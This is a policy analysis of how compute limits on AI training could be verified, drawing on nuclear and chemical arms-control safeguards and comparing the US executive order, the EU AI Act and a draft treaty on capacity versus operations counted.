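The last response is a partial penalty, or a penalty that applies only some of the time, meant to deter operators from splitting one large violation into many ambiguous ones. Over four quarters, the example's remainder would add up to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. But an honest, inefficient operator would have the same gap every quarter, so repeated gaps are weak evidence of cheating, and penalties that increased with each one would punish poor engineering.

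### Who has to prove what

Scher and Thiergart place the burden of proof on the operator, which makes sense where the operator holds the evidence, such as job logs, code and checkpoints. Baker and colleagues add that a verifier could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

That rule doesn't help with an operator that has handed over everything and still can't explain 5.5 million chip-hours. The operator can't prove that it ran no secret job, and it may not fully understand why its own software is slow. But if the verifier had to prove cheating, a dishonest operator could blame bad engineering. It would be fairer to require the operator to provide all the records and access that the agreement specifies, and then require the verifier to find specific evidence against the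 operator's explanation. This would work only if the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a serious violation. If there were more, the operator might have to accept slower network links or switch off some chips until it could explain more of its work.

In a June 2026 working paper, Cankaya discusses a similar problem with technical evidence in general. A failed check doesn't by itself show whether the cause was cheating, a faulty memory chip or a mistake in the verifier's software. The checks deter much less if operators know they can dismiss any anomaly as a malfunction, but if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement.

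Cankaya assumes an operator won't cheat if the chance of detection times the penalty is greater than the expected gain. Uncertainty about the cause of a gap reduces that chance. Suppose a hidden job has a 90 percent chance of leaving a visible gap, but only one gap in five leads to a finding of cheating. The operator then faces an 18 percent chance of punishment.

Cankaya proposes that both sides test the system before relying on it, so that they know which false alarms to expect. They would also agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. In the paper, an operator that can't produce data matching its earlier records fails the check outright, while a rerun that gives a different result leads to an investigation. Cankaya doesn't specify what the investigation would involve, and asks readers how to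 design one that both sides would accept.

Low efficiency doesn't clearly fit either finding. The operator's records may be accurate and the verifier's equipment may work, yet the gap exists because the assumed MFU was too high for that job. Under Cankaya's scheme this would presumably count as an error, fixed by correcting the assumption. The correction should apply only to the job and software the verifier examined, and should expire when either changes. Otherwise an operator could let inspectors study one slow job, obtain a low MFU, and use it to hide faster work for years.

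Cankaya also doubts that totals of operations can reveal hidden AI development, and proposes that the verifier collect evidence that identifies each job. Devices on the network cables would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a group of chips, and the verifier could later ask the operator to explain random samples of that data. An operator could still misstate how long its chips took on a job, but if it used the spare time to train a secret model, it would have to get the model or its answers out through a monitored cable.

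## Unused centrifuges and chemical plants under arms control

Inspectors of uranium plants and chemical factories have dealt for decades with equipment that could make more than its operator declares. Uranium is the closer parallel to AI chips. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, while bombs usually need about 90 percent. To raise the share, operators spin uranium gas in centrifuges, which move the heavier uranium-238 toward the wall. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so operators connect thousands of them with pipes into cascades.

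### Enrichment capacity and declared output

Oak Ridge National Laboratory calls separative capacity the best measure of what an enrichment plant can do. Engineers count it in separative work units (SWU). The work that a task takes is

$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $F$, $P$ and $W$ are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste, and each $x$ is the share of uranium-235 in the corresponding stream. In Oak Ridge's worked example, a kilogram of 3 percent product takes 5.98 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 4.98 kilograms of waste at 0.25 percent. The formula gives 3.8 SWU for this enrichment.

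A large commercial plant with a capacity of 3 million SWU a year could make about 790 tonnes of 3 percent enriched uranium a year. If its operator declared 500 tonnes, more than a third of the capacity would be unexplained. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a state with 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form might be able to build a bomb. Making that much at 90 percent enrichment takes about 5,800 SWU, so the unexplained capacity would be enough for nearly 190 bombs. An inspector who only subtracted declared output from capacity could not tell whether the rest was idle or secretly in use, and a verifier would have the same problem with an AI cluster declared to be half used.

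Inspectors ask about capacity through the IAEA's questionnaire for enrichment plants, which has separate entries for design capacity and expected yearly throughput. But they mainly check the uranium, because centrifuges only divide it into two streams and everything that goes in must come out. The balance for 500 tonnes of product is as follows.

| Stream | Uranium (tonnes) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (tonnes) |
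|---|---|---|---|
| Natural feed | 2,989 | 0.71% | 21.2 |
| Product | 500 | 3% | 15.0 |
| Waste | 2,489 | 0.25% | 6.2 |

If some centrifuges stood idle or worked badly, the plant would take in less feed, but its uranium accounts would still balance. Inspectors therefore don't have to decide whether the operator's explanation for low output is believable. Instead, they check the accounts by weighing randomly chosen cylinders of uranium, measuring the enrichment through the cylinder wall with radiation detectors, and sending samples to a laboratory (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*).

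A dishonest operator could keep the material balance intact by bringing in undeclared feed and secretly removing the product and waste. Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues (2009), in *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6 Feed, Product*, note that the standard 1983 inspection method did not address this. The IAEA's threshold for low-enriched uranium is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, or 2.5 tonnes of 3 percent product. The plant in the example could make that in 28 hours, and no comparison with its yearly capacity would reveal it. But the operator would have to move 15 tonnes of uranium in and out of the plant without an inspector noticing.

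To catch undeclared feed, the IAEA began combining random inspections with a "mailbox", a secure electronic account where the operator records each day's movements of uranium. The operator must commit to its figures before it knows whether inspectors will come to check them.

### Material unaccounted for

Even an honest operator's uranium never balances exactly. Scales and detectors have errors, and some uranium sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA calculates the difference, called material unaccounted for (MUF), as

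$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

where $P_B$ is the stock at the start of the period, $X$ the additions, $Y$ the removals and $P_E$ the measured stock at the end. Inspectors compare MUF with its standard deviation, $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$, which they work out from the known errors of the instruments. Boyer and colleagues give two thresholds. At twice the standard deviation, about 5 percent of honest balances would cause a false alarm. At three times, the level for declaring a diversion, about 0.3 percent would. An operator who stole exactly the threshold amount would have an even chance of escaping detection, because measurement error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it.

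The IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 0.2 percent in material accounting at enrichment plants, the smallest for any kind of plant that handles loose material. At a plant with a capacity of 3 million SWU a year, that still equals about 0.7 times the 75-kilogram threshold for enriched product. At that size, the alarm level for product is almost twice the amount inspectors want to detect. Boyer and colleagues conclude that large plants need safeguards beyond accounting, such as instruments that continuously measure the flow and enrichment of the gas in the pipes.

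Inspectors also add up MUF over several years, which makes steady theft easier to detect. Over four years the loss quadruples, while the uncertainty only doubles if the measurement errors are independent. Durst and colleagues write that the IAEA may do further checks, including measuring the uranium stuck in equipment, when the running total approaches 75 kilograms of uranium-235. If the total stays at or above that amount, the agency may declare an anomaly and report it to its governing board.

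### Plants that have stopped

An idle enrichment plant stays under inspection. The IAEA calls a plant "shut-down" if it isn't operating but still holds nuclear material and could restart quickly. It becomes "closed-down" when operations have stopped permanently and the material has been removed. Inspectors keep the right to check the plant's design until the operator has removed or disabled the essential equipment.

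Capacity also affects how much inspection the IAEA may carry out. The yearly maximum depends on the plant's stock, its throughput or the most it could produce, whichever is largest. For a plant that could make 790 tonnes of 3 percent uranium, the formula allows about 380 person-days of inspection a year. If the IAEA counted only an actual output of 500 tonnes, the maximum would be about 280. An operator therefore can't lower the maximum by leaving centrifuges unused, although the IAEA plans fewer inspections during long shutdowns.

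### Surplus centrifuges in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited the number of centrifuges Iran could have installed. Iran had about 19,000, and roughly half of them were not enriching uranium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015) gives the new limit as 6,104 installed centrifuges, of which 5,060, all at the Natanz plant, could enrich uranium. According to Middle East Eye's *The Iran nuclear agreement in a nutshell*, the other 1,044 stayed at the underground Fordow site. A third of those would make isotopes for medicine and research without any uranium, and the rest would stand idle.

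Arms Control Wonk's *Iran Deal* (2015) reprints the clause that limits "total installed uranium enrichment capacity" at Natanz, so Iran could not leave extra centrifuges in place and promise not to run them. It had to put them in storage under continuous IAEA monitoring and, according to a summary from Senator Joe Manchin, also remove the pipework connecting them. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grading the Iran Nuclear Deal* notes that Iran could use the stored centrifuges only as replacements. By January 2016 the IAEA had certified the removal of more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

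Negotiators based the numbers partly on breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. American officials put it at two to three months before the deal and at least a year under it. A rough calculation gives similar results. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated that 5,060 centrifuges could make 1,400 to 2,000 kilograms of 3.5 percent uranium gas a year, which implies 4,600 to 6,500 SWU. Starting from natural uranium, they would need 11 to 15 months to produce the 5,800 SWU required for a bomb. The 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium that Iran could keep would shorten this by nearly a fifth.

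Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Boyer and colleagues estimate that enriching such material to 90 percent takes about a third of the work required when starting from natural uranium. With half of Iran's 19,000 centrifuges running, this would have taken 8 to 12 weeks. Starting the idle half, which had produced nothing, would have cut that warning time to 4 to 6 weeks.

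In a year, the permitted centrifuges could also make five to seven times as much low-enriched uranium as Iran was allowed to keep. The deal therefore had to limit the stockpile as well as the centrifuges, and inspectors had to check both.

### What became of the monitoring

The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in stages in 2019 and later reduced the IAEA's monitoring. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November that Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites.

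Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. In its November report, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or condition, or whether it held nuclear material. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA replies that blaming Iran for the disruption confuses cause and effect.

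Seals have failed to keep idle equipment out of use before. Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program* reports that in December 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at a pond holding some 8,000 spent fuel rods and at two plants it had agreed to freeze. It then expelled the last two inspectors. The broken seals gave other governments a clear warning but could not stop North Korea from restarting the plants. Monitored storage is therefore most useful when the equipment would take a long time to restart.

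### Capacity and quantity in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines a facility's production capacity as the amount of a specific chemical it could make in a year with the process it actually uses or plans to use. The text published by the OPCW, which carries out inspections under the treaty, equates this with nameplate capacity, or with design capacity if no nameplate figure exists. Nameplate capacity is the output the plant has shown in one or more test runs under conditions that maximize quantity, while design capacity is calculated theoretically.

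A chip's published peak rate is closer to design capacity than to nameplate capacity, because no real job reaches it. A verifier could get a nameplate figure by running a large matrix multiplication on the chip. At an H100's practical limit of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, 10,000 chips could perform 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, compared with the 2.6 × 10^25 implied by the published peak. The convention also defines capacity for one chemical and one process, much as a chip's capacity depends on the number format.

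Capacity matters most for plants built to make weapons. States had to declare every such facility they had owned since 1 January 1946, including those that had been idle for decades. They had to stop production at once and close the facilities within 90 days. The annex to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* lists possible closure measures, such as disconnecting production equipment, blocking pipes with metal plates and cutting off routes for heavy transport. Inspectors could then monitor the closed site, but the state still had to destroy it or, in exceptional cases, convert it to peaceful use. The OPCW requires states to specify in each annual destruction plan how much capacity they will destroy, and to report afterward how much they destroyed.

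Declarations by ordinary industry depend mainly on quantities. The convention lists chemicals in three schedules, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1. A plant must declare a Schedule 2 chemical if it produced, processed or consumed more than a set amount in any of the previous three years, or expects to in the next year. The amount is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. For Schedule 3, which covers chemicals with large industrial uses, a plant must declare production above 30 tonnes in a year.

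A factory that could make thousands of tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, but made only 29, therefore has nothing to declare under that rule. The three-year period for Schedule 2 partly closes this gap, because a plant that stops production must still be declared for a time. States accepted these gaps because a capacity rule would have covered a huge number of harmless factories.

The strictest physical limit applies to Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents. A state may keep one small facility to make them for purposes such as medical research. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. An inspector can check these limits with a tape measure, whether or not the facility is running.

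### What carries over to AI chips

Counting carries over best. The IAEA distinguishes loose material, where it expects small discrepancies, from separate items such as fuel rods, where any discrepancy indicates a problem. Chips are separate items with serial numbers, so a verifier could apply the stricter rule to them. It wouldn't need to examine every chip. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

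$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/D}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $D$ the number missing or false, and $\beta$ the acceptable chance of finding none of these. If an operator had replaced 100 of 10,000 chips with dummies, a random check of 228 would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one.

The Iran deal's rule on replacements would also work for chips if the limit specified the chip model, or applied to computing capacity instead of the number of chips. For ten years Iran could enrich only with its first centrifuge model, so replacing a broken machine did not raise capacity. But an operator who replaced H100s with the same number of Rubin chips would quadruple its 16-bit capacity.

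The arms control practice of dismantling idle equipment also applies to AI clusters. According to Oak Ridge, a centrifuge cascade takes about an hour to reach its normal output, so a connected but idle cascade could start work about as quickly as an idle server. The Iran deal made restarting slower by removing the centrifuges and their pipes. Disconnecting chips or moving them to monitored storage would have the same effect, whereas chips that stay connected can change task within hours.

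Random visits would be less effective at AI clusters than at enrichment plants. Durst and colleagues report three to six short-notice random inspections a year at those plants. At a cluster, even six would have only a 30 percent chance of catching a hidden job that lasted three weeks. More visits would help, and a mailbox where the operator recorded each chip's status every hour would make it harder for the operator to change its account later. But the verifier would still need meters to monitor the chips between visits.

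Operators and governments usually refuse to allow cameras in centrifuge halls because they want to protect commercial secrets, so the IAEA agrees with them on a limited number of unannounced visits. An AI company might accept similar terms for its server rooms, with power meters on the cables outside.

### What fails without a stock of material

Material accounting fails for AI because computation leaves no material to measure. The operator of a hidden enrichment run has to hide both the product and the waste. A hidden training run produces a model, which fits on a single drive even at the size of Llama 3 405B. The operator can copy it any number of times, so an inspector who found one copy would not know whether there were others.

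Electricity is an AI cluster's closest equivalent to uranium feed, since a verifier can measure how much goes in. But the uranium-235 in an enrichment plant's feed must equal the total in its product and waste, however the plant is run, while the number of operations per kilowatt-hour varies, as the A100 tests showed.

The statistical threshold would also be hard to apply to AI clusters. In the earlier example of an operator with 18.5 million active chip-hours, 5.5 million (30 percent) remained unexplained even though the operator's low-efficiency claim was honest. If the verifier could account for chip-hours to within 0.2 percent (one standard deviation), three standard deviations would be only about 110,000 chip-hours. A job at 50 percent MFU could perform about 2 × 10^23 operations with that many chip-hours, a fifth of the draft treaty's limit.

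The errors also come from different sources. Inspectors can measure how much a scale's readings vary by testing it against known weights. But an error in the assumed MFU is likely to be in the same direction every quarter, so it would accumulate in the running total just as a steady theft of uranium does.

Enrichment plants and AI clusters differ most after a gap in monitoring. Inspectors who return to an enrichment plant can measure the remaining uranium and compare it with their last verified figures. This could be very difficult at Iran's bombed sites, but some of the evidence may still exist. A verifier who returned to an AI cluster could confirm that all the chips were present and still learn nothing about what they had computed. If the meters on 10,000 H100s failed for ten days, the chips could have performed 4.3 × 10^24 operations in that time at 50 percent MFU. That is over four times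 the draft treaty's limit, and a later count of the chips would not reveal it.

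## Rules that count installed capacity and rules that count operations performed

A rule can apply to installed capacity, which is the most the chips could have computed, or to the operations they actually performed. A chip count is enough to determine the capacity but not the operations performed. An unused chip counts in full under a capacity rule and not at all under a rule about operations.

### The American order of 2023

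Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set thresholds for both installed capacity and operations performed. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power if its machines were in one data center, were connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and together had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training (Federal Register, 2023). A separate threshold covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

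The cluster trigger required only possession, so a connected chip counted even if it never ran. A chip in a warehouse didn't count because it wasn't part of a network. Neither chip counted toward the model trigger, which was based on operations performed. The two thresholds were fairly consistent, since a cluster exactly at the limit would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization. But a cluster half that size would have avoided the cluster trigger and needed only 58 days to perform the same number of operations.

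Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order didn't make clear which number format companies should use. The format greatly changes how many chips it takes to reach 10^20 operations per second. An operator would have needed about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit format, or half as many in 8-bit. With NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips, 25,000 would be enough in 16-bit format and fewer than 3,000 in 4-bit.

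The Commerce Department's proposed rule under the order (Federal Register, 2024) settled some of this by excluding "sparse" peak rates and counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it still named no number format. It also raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in one data center.

Companies would have notified the department every quarter of any cluster or training run they planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. They would have had 30 days to answer questions about their training plans, security, and safety tests. The listed topics didn't include how busy a cluster had been, so an operator would have had no reason to claim that its cluster was idle. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

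In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to computing thresholds. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposed rule in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized the rule.

### The European formula

The European Union's AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to each model, so it counts operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer estimate them from its hardware:

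$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time they were in use, $H$ their peak rate and $U$ their average utilization. Unused chips add nothing to $C$, and claiming low utilization reduces it. A developer that trained one model on 10,000 H100s for 30 days would report 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, but 0.90 × 10^25 at 35 percent, which is below the threshold.

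The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgment, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. If the other three numbers were exact, a developer that reported 40 percent utilization could have a true utilization anywhere from 28 to 52 percent. A developer that used 10^25 FLOP could also report 7.7 × 10^24, well below the threshold.

The Commission expects the developer to support $U$ by documenting its method, its assumptions and the uncertainty in the estimate. It doesn't ask for job logs or meter readings in its instructions. In two worked examples, the Commission took developers' published chip-hours and assumed 50 percent utilization. If the true figure were 35 percent, both results would be at the edge of the permitted error.

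A developer may instead calculate operations from the model's design, at six operations per parameter per token for ordinary language models. That method doesn't involve utilization, so a regulator could compare the two results. The Commission can demand information and evaluate models, so it could request the logs behind a doubtful figure. Since August 2026 it can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

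The guidelines also define which operations count. Developers must include the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even data they discarded. They may leave out recomputation, safety tests and experiments run only to inform researchers. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. These rules make sense for classifying a model, but they exclude much of a fleet's computation, including most of what it does for research.

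### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes advanced AI would probably cause human extinction if developed under current conditions. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and it uses a capacity rule to decide which sites inspectors must monitor. The chips at an unmonitored site could not have more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their combined memory could not exceed that of 16 H100s either, which is 1,280 gigabytes.

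Chips count together if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work on the same job. Boxes of unused or broken chips in a warehouse would therefore count, though they would not under the American order.

Inside monitored sites, the draft treaty regulates operations performed rather than installed capacity. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would continuously verify the total use of the chips. The draft counts total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that operators can't gain by their choice of number format.

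The draft is less clear about how to convert newer chips. It defines an H100-equivalent either by 16-bit speed or by speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A Rubin chip equals about four H100s by its 16-bit speed, but almost nine when the second measure uses its 8-bit or 4-bit speed.

| Rule | Connected but idle chip | Chip in storage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, cluster trigger | Counts in full | Doesn't count | Revoked |
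| US order, model trigger | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Revoked |
| EU threshold for models | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | In force |
| Draft treaty, limit on unmonitored sites | Counts in full | Counts in full | Proposal only |

Congress has not replaced the American order. In *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, St. George (2026) reported in September that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. That month, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

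Several bills were still pending in the autumn. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, with a weaker draft that Anthropic had circulated. *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a November bill that would require AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year. Idle chips would count toward that threshold if it is based on the power a site could draw. If it is based on actual draw, an operator could stay below it by leaving chips unused.

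### The case for counting capacity

Inspectors can count chips, but they have to infer operations from logs, meters and the operator's account. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, write that physical chips are easier to control in a way others can verify than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. They judge that states could not verify rules about data center computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Until then, a rival state would have much better evidence of how many chips a cluster has than of how many operations it has performed.

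A capacity rule also takes account of what idle chips could do next. The breakout time for a group of chips is

$$t = t_{\text{start}} + \frac{C - C_0}{N \times P \times u}$$

where $C$ is the prohibited amount, $C_0$ the part that the operator has already completed, $N$ the number of chips, $P$ the peak rate of each and $u$ their utilization. The start-up time $t_{\text{start}}$ is a few hours for connected chips that lack only customers, and months for chips that still need a building.

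For 100,000 connected H100s at 40 percent utilization, the calculation is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.40} \approx 2.5 \text{ million seconds}$$

or about 29 days. If the operator had already completed half of the run under a permit, it would need only 15 days more. With 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization, even the full run would take 12 days. A verifier should therefore calculate breakout time from the best performance the operator might achieve, whatever efficiency it reports for its declared work.

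An operator can extend this breakout time only by disconnecting the chips, storing them or giving them up, not by promising to leave them idle. The draft treaty would also allow limits on the world's annual production of AI chips, because a growing stock would shorten the breakout time of any state that left the agreement.

Some people would go further and remove the chips. MIRI's researchers estimate that if states decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against proposing this because it would also end the chips' useful work, and because they think inspectors could monitor the chips well enough.

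A capacity rule still depends on a utilization figure, but the rule's drafters choose it, not the operator. MIRI's figure of 16 H100s assumes 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization. At that speed, 16 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. With 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization, 10^24 would take five years. The drafters can safely assume high efficiency because an honest owner whose 16 chips run slowly doesn't have to explain why.

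The limit slows prohibited work but does not prevent it. On MIRI's assumptions, the owner of 16 unmonitored H100s could perform 5 × 10^24 operations over ten years, which is five times the ban's threshold. The treaty's drafters call such a run "somewhat impractical", and the model would probably be out of date by the time the run finished, unless training methods had also stopped improving.

Many small sites working together would be a greater danger. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across several data centers with little loss of efficiency. In that case, 100 sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10^24 operations in about a week. The draft treaty would count sites working on the same job as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were working together.

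### The case for counting operations

The argument for the European rule is that any danger comes from the trained model, and idle chips don't train models. A model that took 10^25 operations to train is the same whether its developer used 10,000 chips or 100,000. Counting chips would put a heavier burden on a developer that kept spares, bought too early or built for peak demand.

A rule that counts installed capacity would favor efficient operators. Suppose an agreement allowed each company 100,000 H100s. A company at xAI's reported 11 percent utilization would perform 2.8 × 10^25 operations a month, while one at 40 percent would perform 10^26, nearly four times as many, under the same limit. The rule would also put China's underused AI centers at a disadvantage, because their idle chips would count toward the limit.

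A supporter of capacity rules could reply that the inefficient company has the same chips and could improve its software at any time. ByteDance raised the efficiency of one training job by more than half without changing its purpose. If a limit were set on the assumption that a company would stay inefficient, each improvement would let the company do more work than intended. This reply seems right for a treaty between rivals, but it is a weak reason to impose heavy inspections on a company that only wants spare servers for the evening.

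Efficiency gains also let the same number of chips produce more capable models. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of AI capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to keep preventing models of the same capability. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods. It also lets the head of the treaty's technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days before the leading states must agree.

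But better training methods weaken a limit on operations just as quickly, because 10^24 operations would produce a more capable model each year. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations suggests that the American order's model trigger would have missed them, though the cluster trigger could still have covered the data centers where Anthropic trained them. Only gains in hardware and utilization weaken capacity rules without also weakening limits on operations, and a verifier can adjust for faster hardware by counting capacity in H100-equivalents.

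The main weakness of counting operations is that someone has to establish the utilization. Europe can tolerate a 30 percent error partly because it regulates companies under its own laws and can fine them. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that domestic companies are usually less willing to break the law than states that sign a treaty. In an agreement between rival states, a 30 percent error on a run of 10^26 operations would leave 3 × 10^25 operations uncertain, almost as many as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B.

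### Counting both

The two measures work better together. Scher and Thiergart's approach, as MIRI summarizes it, is to find the chips first, then check their use through logs, repeated samples of the work and outside measurements such as power and network traffic. An operator would declare its full capacity, including idle and broken chips, and then account for how it used them. Using the compute accounting in the RAND proposal, the verifier could then require that

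$$R \times P \times u_{\text{max}} < C$$

where $R$ is the number of unexplained chip-hours, $P$ the peak operations per hour, $u_{\text{max}}$ the highest believable utilization and $C$ the prohibited amount. An honest operator could have idle chips and slow software as long as the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a violation.

The next table shows the largest share of chip-hours that could remain unexplained for 100,000 H100s over 90 days, assuming a hidden job would run in 16-bit format at 50 percent utilization.

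| Prohibited amount | Largest unexplained share in one 90-day period | Share per period if the total must last a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 26% | 6.5% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.6% | 0.65% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.26% | 0.065% |

The right-hand column applies to a hidden run that continues from one period to the next. The honest operator in the RAND example could not explain about a quarter of its chip-hours. On a cluster ten times as large, the same unexplained share would just meet a limit of 10^26 operations in one period but far exceed it over two.

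With a limit of 10^24 operations, the requirement is too strict for any current accounting method to meet for a cluster this large. The operator would have to reduce $R$ physically, such as by switching chips off, or give the unexplained chips slow links to limit what they could do together. The combined approach therefore becomes more like a capacity rule as the limit on operations gets stricter.

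The operator could choose between these options. A company with good records might prefer to disclose more and keep its chips ready, while a military data center might prefer to give up some capacity and keep its work secret. The combined approach is therefore more flexible than either rule alone, but it also requires the most inspection. The verifier has to find the chips, confirm the idle time and check the declared work, and a serious mistake in any of these steps could hide a violation.

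### Caps on one run, caps on total use, and halts

If an agreement caps the size of a single training run, short idle periods matter little. A chip that is free for nine seconds between tasks can't contribute much to a job that needs thousands of chips at once. The verifier can concentrate on long blocks of unexplained time at clusters large enough to finish a prohibited run within a realistic time. It also has to check whether several declared runs were parts of one larger run, since an operator could divide a run of 10^26 operations into ten that each looked acceptable.

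Under a cap on total use, by contrast, every operation counts. Suppose a company may perform no more than 10^26 operations a year. A fleet of about 3,200 H100s could not exceed that in 16-bit format even if it ran at its published peak all year, so the verifier would only need to count the chips and confirm the number format. With 100,000 H100s, the company would have to stay below 3.2 percent of its capacity. Its case for compliance would then depend entirely on its claims that chips were idle or running at low efficiency. If it reported using 2 percent but used 4, it would violate the cap even without a secret project.

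For a cap on total use, it would therefore be simpler to make operators reduce their fleets until capacity is reasonably close to permitted use. An operator that wants to keep a large reserve could pay for the meters and inspections needed to show that the reserve is idle.

Under a complete halt on AI computation, the only acceptable utilization would be zero. Operators would have little justification for leaving chips powered but idle. The number of chips would still matter because it would determine how quickly someone could break the halt.

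MIRI's draft would halt only large-scale training and let operators continue to run existing models for customers. This makes verification harder, because a busy chip may be doing permitted work and inspectors have to determine whether it is. The draft also limits further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10^23 operations. At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 connected H100s would reach that limit in 42 minutes, and 1,000 would reach it in about three days.

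### How often to inspect

The following table shows how many idle H100s could complete a prohibited run between two inspections, again at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit format.

| Time between inspections | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 29,000 | 290,000 | 2.9 million |
| 7 days | 4,200 | 42,000 | 420,000 |
| 30 days | 975 | 9,750 | 97,500 |
| 90 days | 325 | 3,250 | 32,500 |

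A smaller fleet isn't automatically safe, because the operator could pause a hidden run for each inspection and resume it afterward. Meters or seals therefore have to cover the time between visits.

The draft treaty requires states to update their register of chips every 90 days. That is reasonable for an inventory, since inspectors would also approve each transfer, but 325 connected H100s could perform enough operations in 90 days to break the training ban. This is presumably why the draft adds continuous monitoring of use. The American proposal also relied on quarterly reports, and 100,000 H100s could have completed three runs of 10^26 operations between one report and the next. Only an honest company would have given notice of those runs, up to six months ahead.

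Even with continuous meters, the breakout time has to be longer than the time it takes someone to read the data, investigate an anomaly and decide what to do. If the verifier reviewed the readings from 100,000 idle H100s once a month, a run of 10^26 operations could finish before the first review. Weekly reviews would leave at least 22 days to investigate and respond, or 16 if the chips reached 50 percent utilization. The same chips could reach a limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours, and inspectors might take longer than that to get to the site. With a limit that low, the verifier would have to require most of the chips to stay switched off, in storage or in small groups with slow links.
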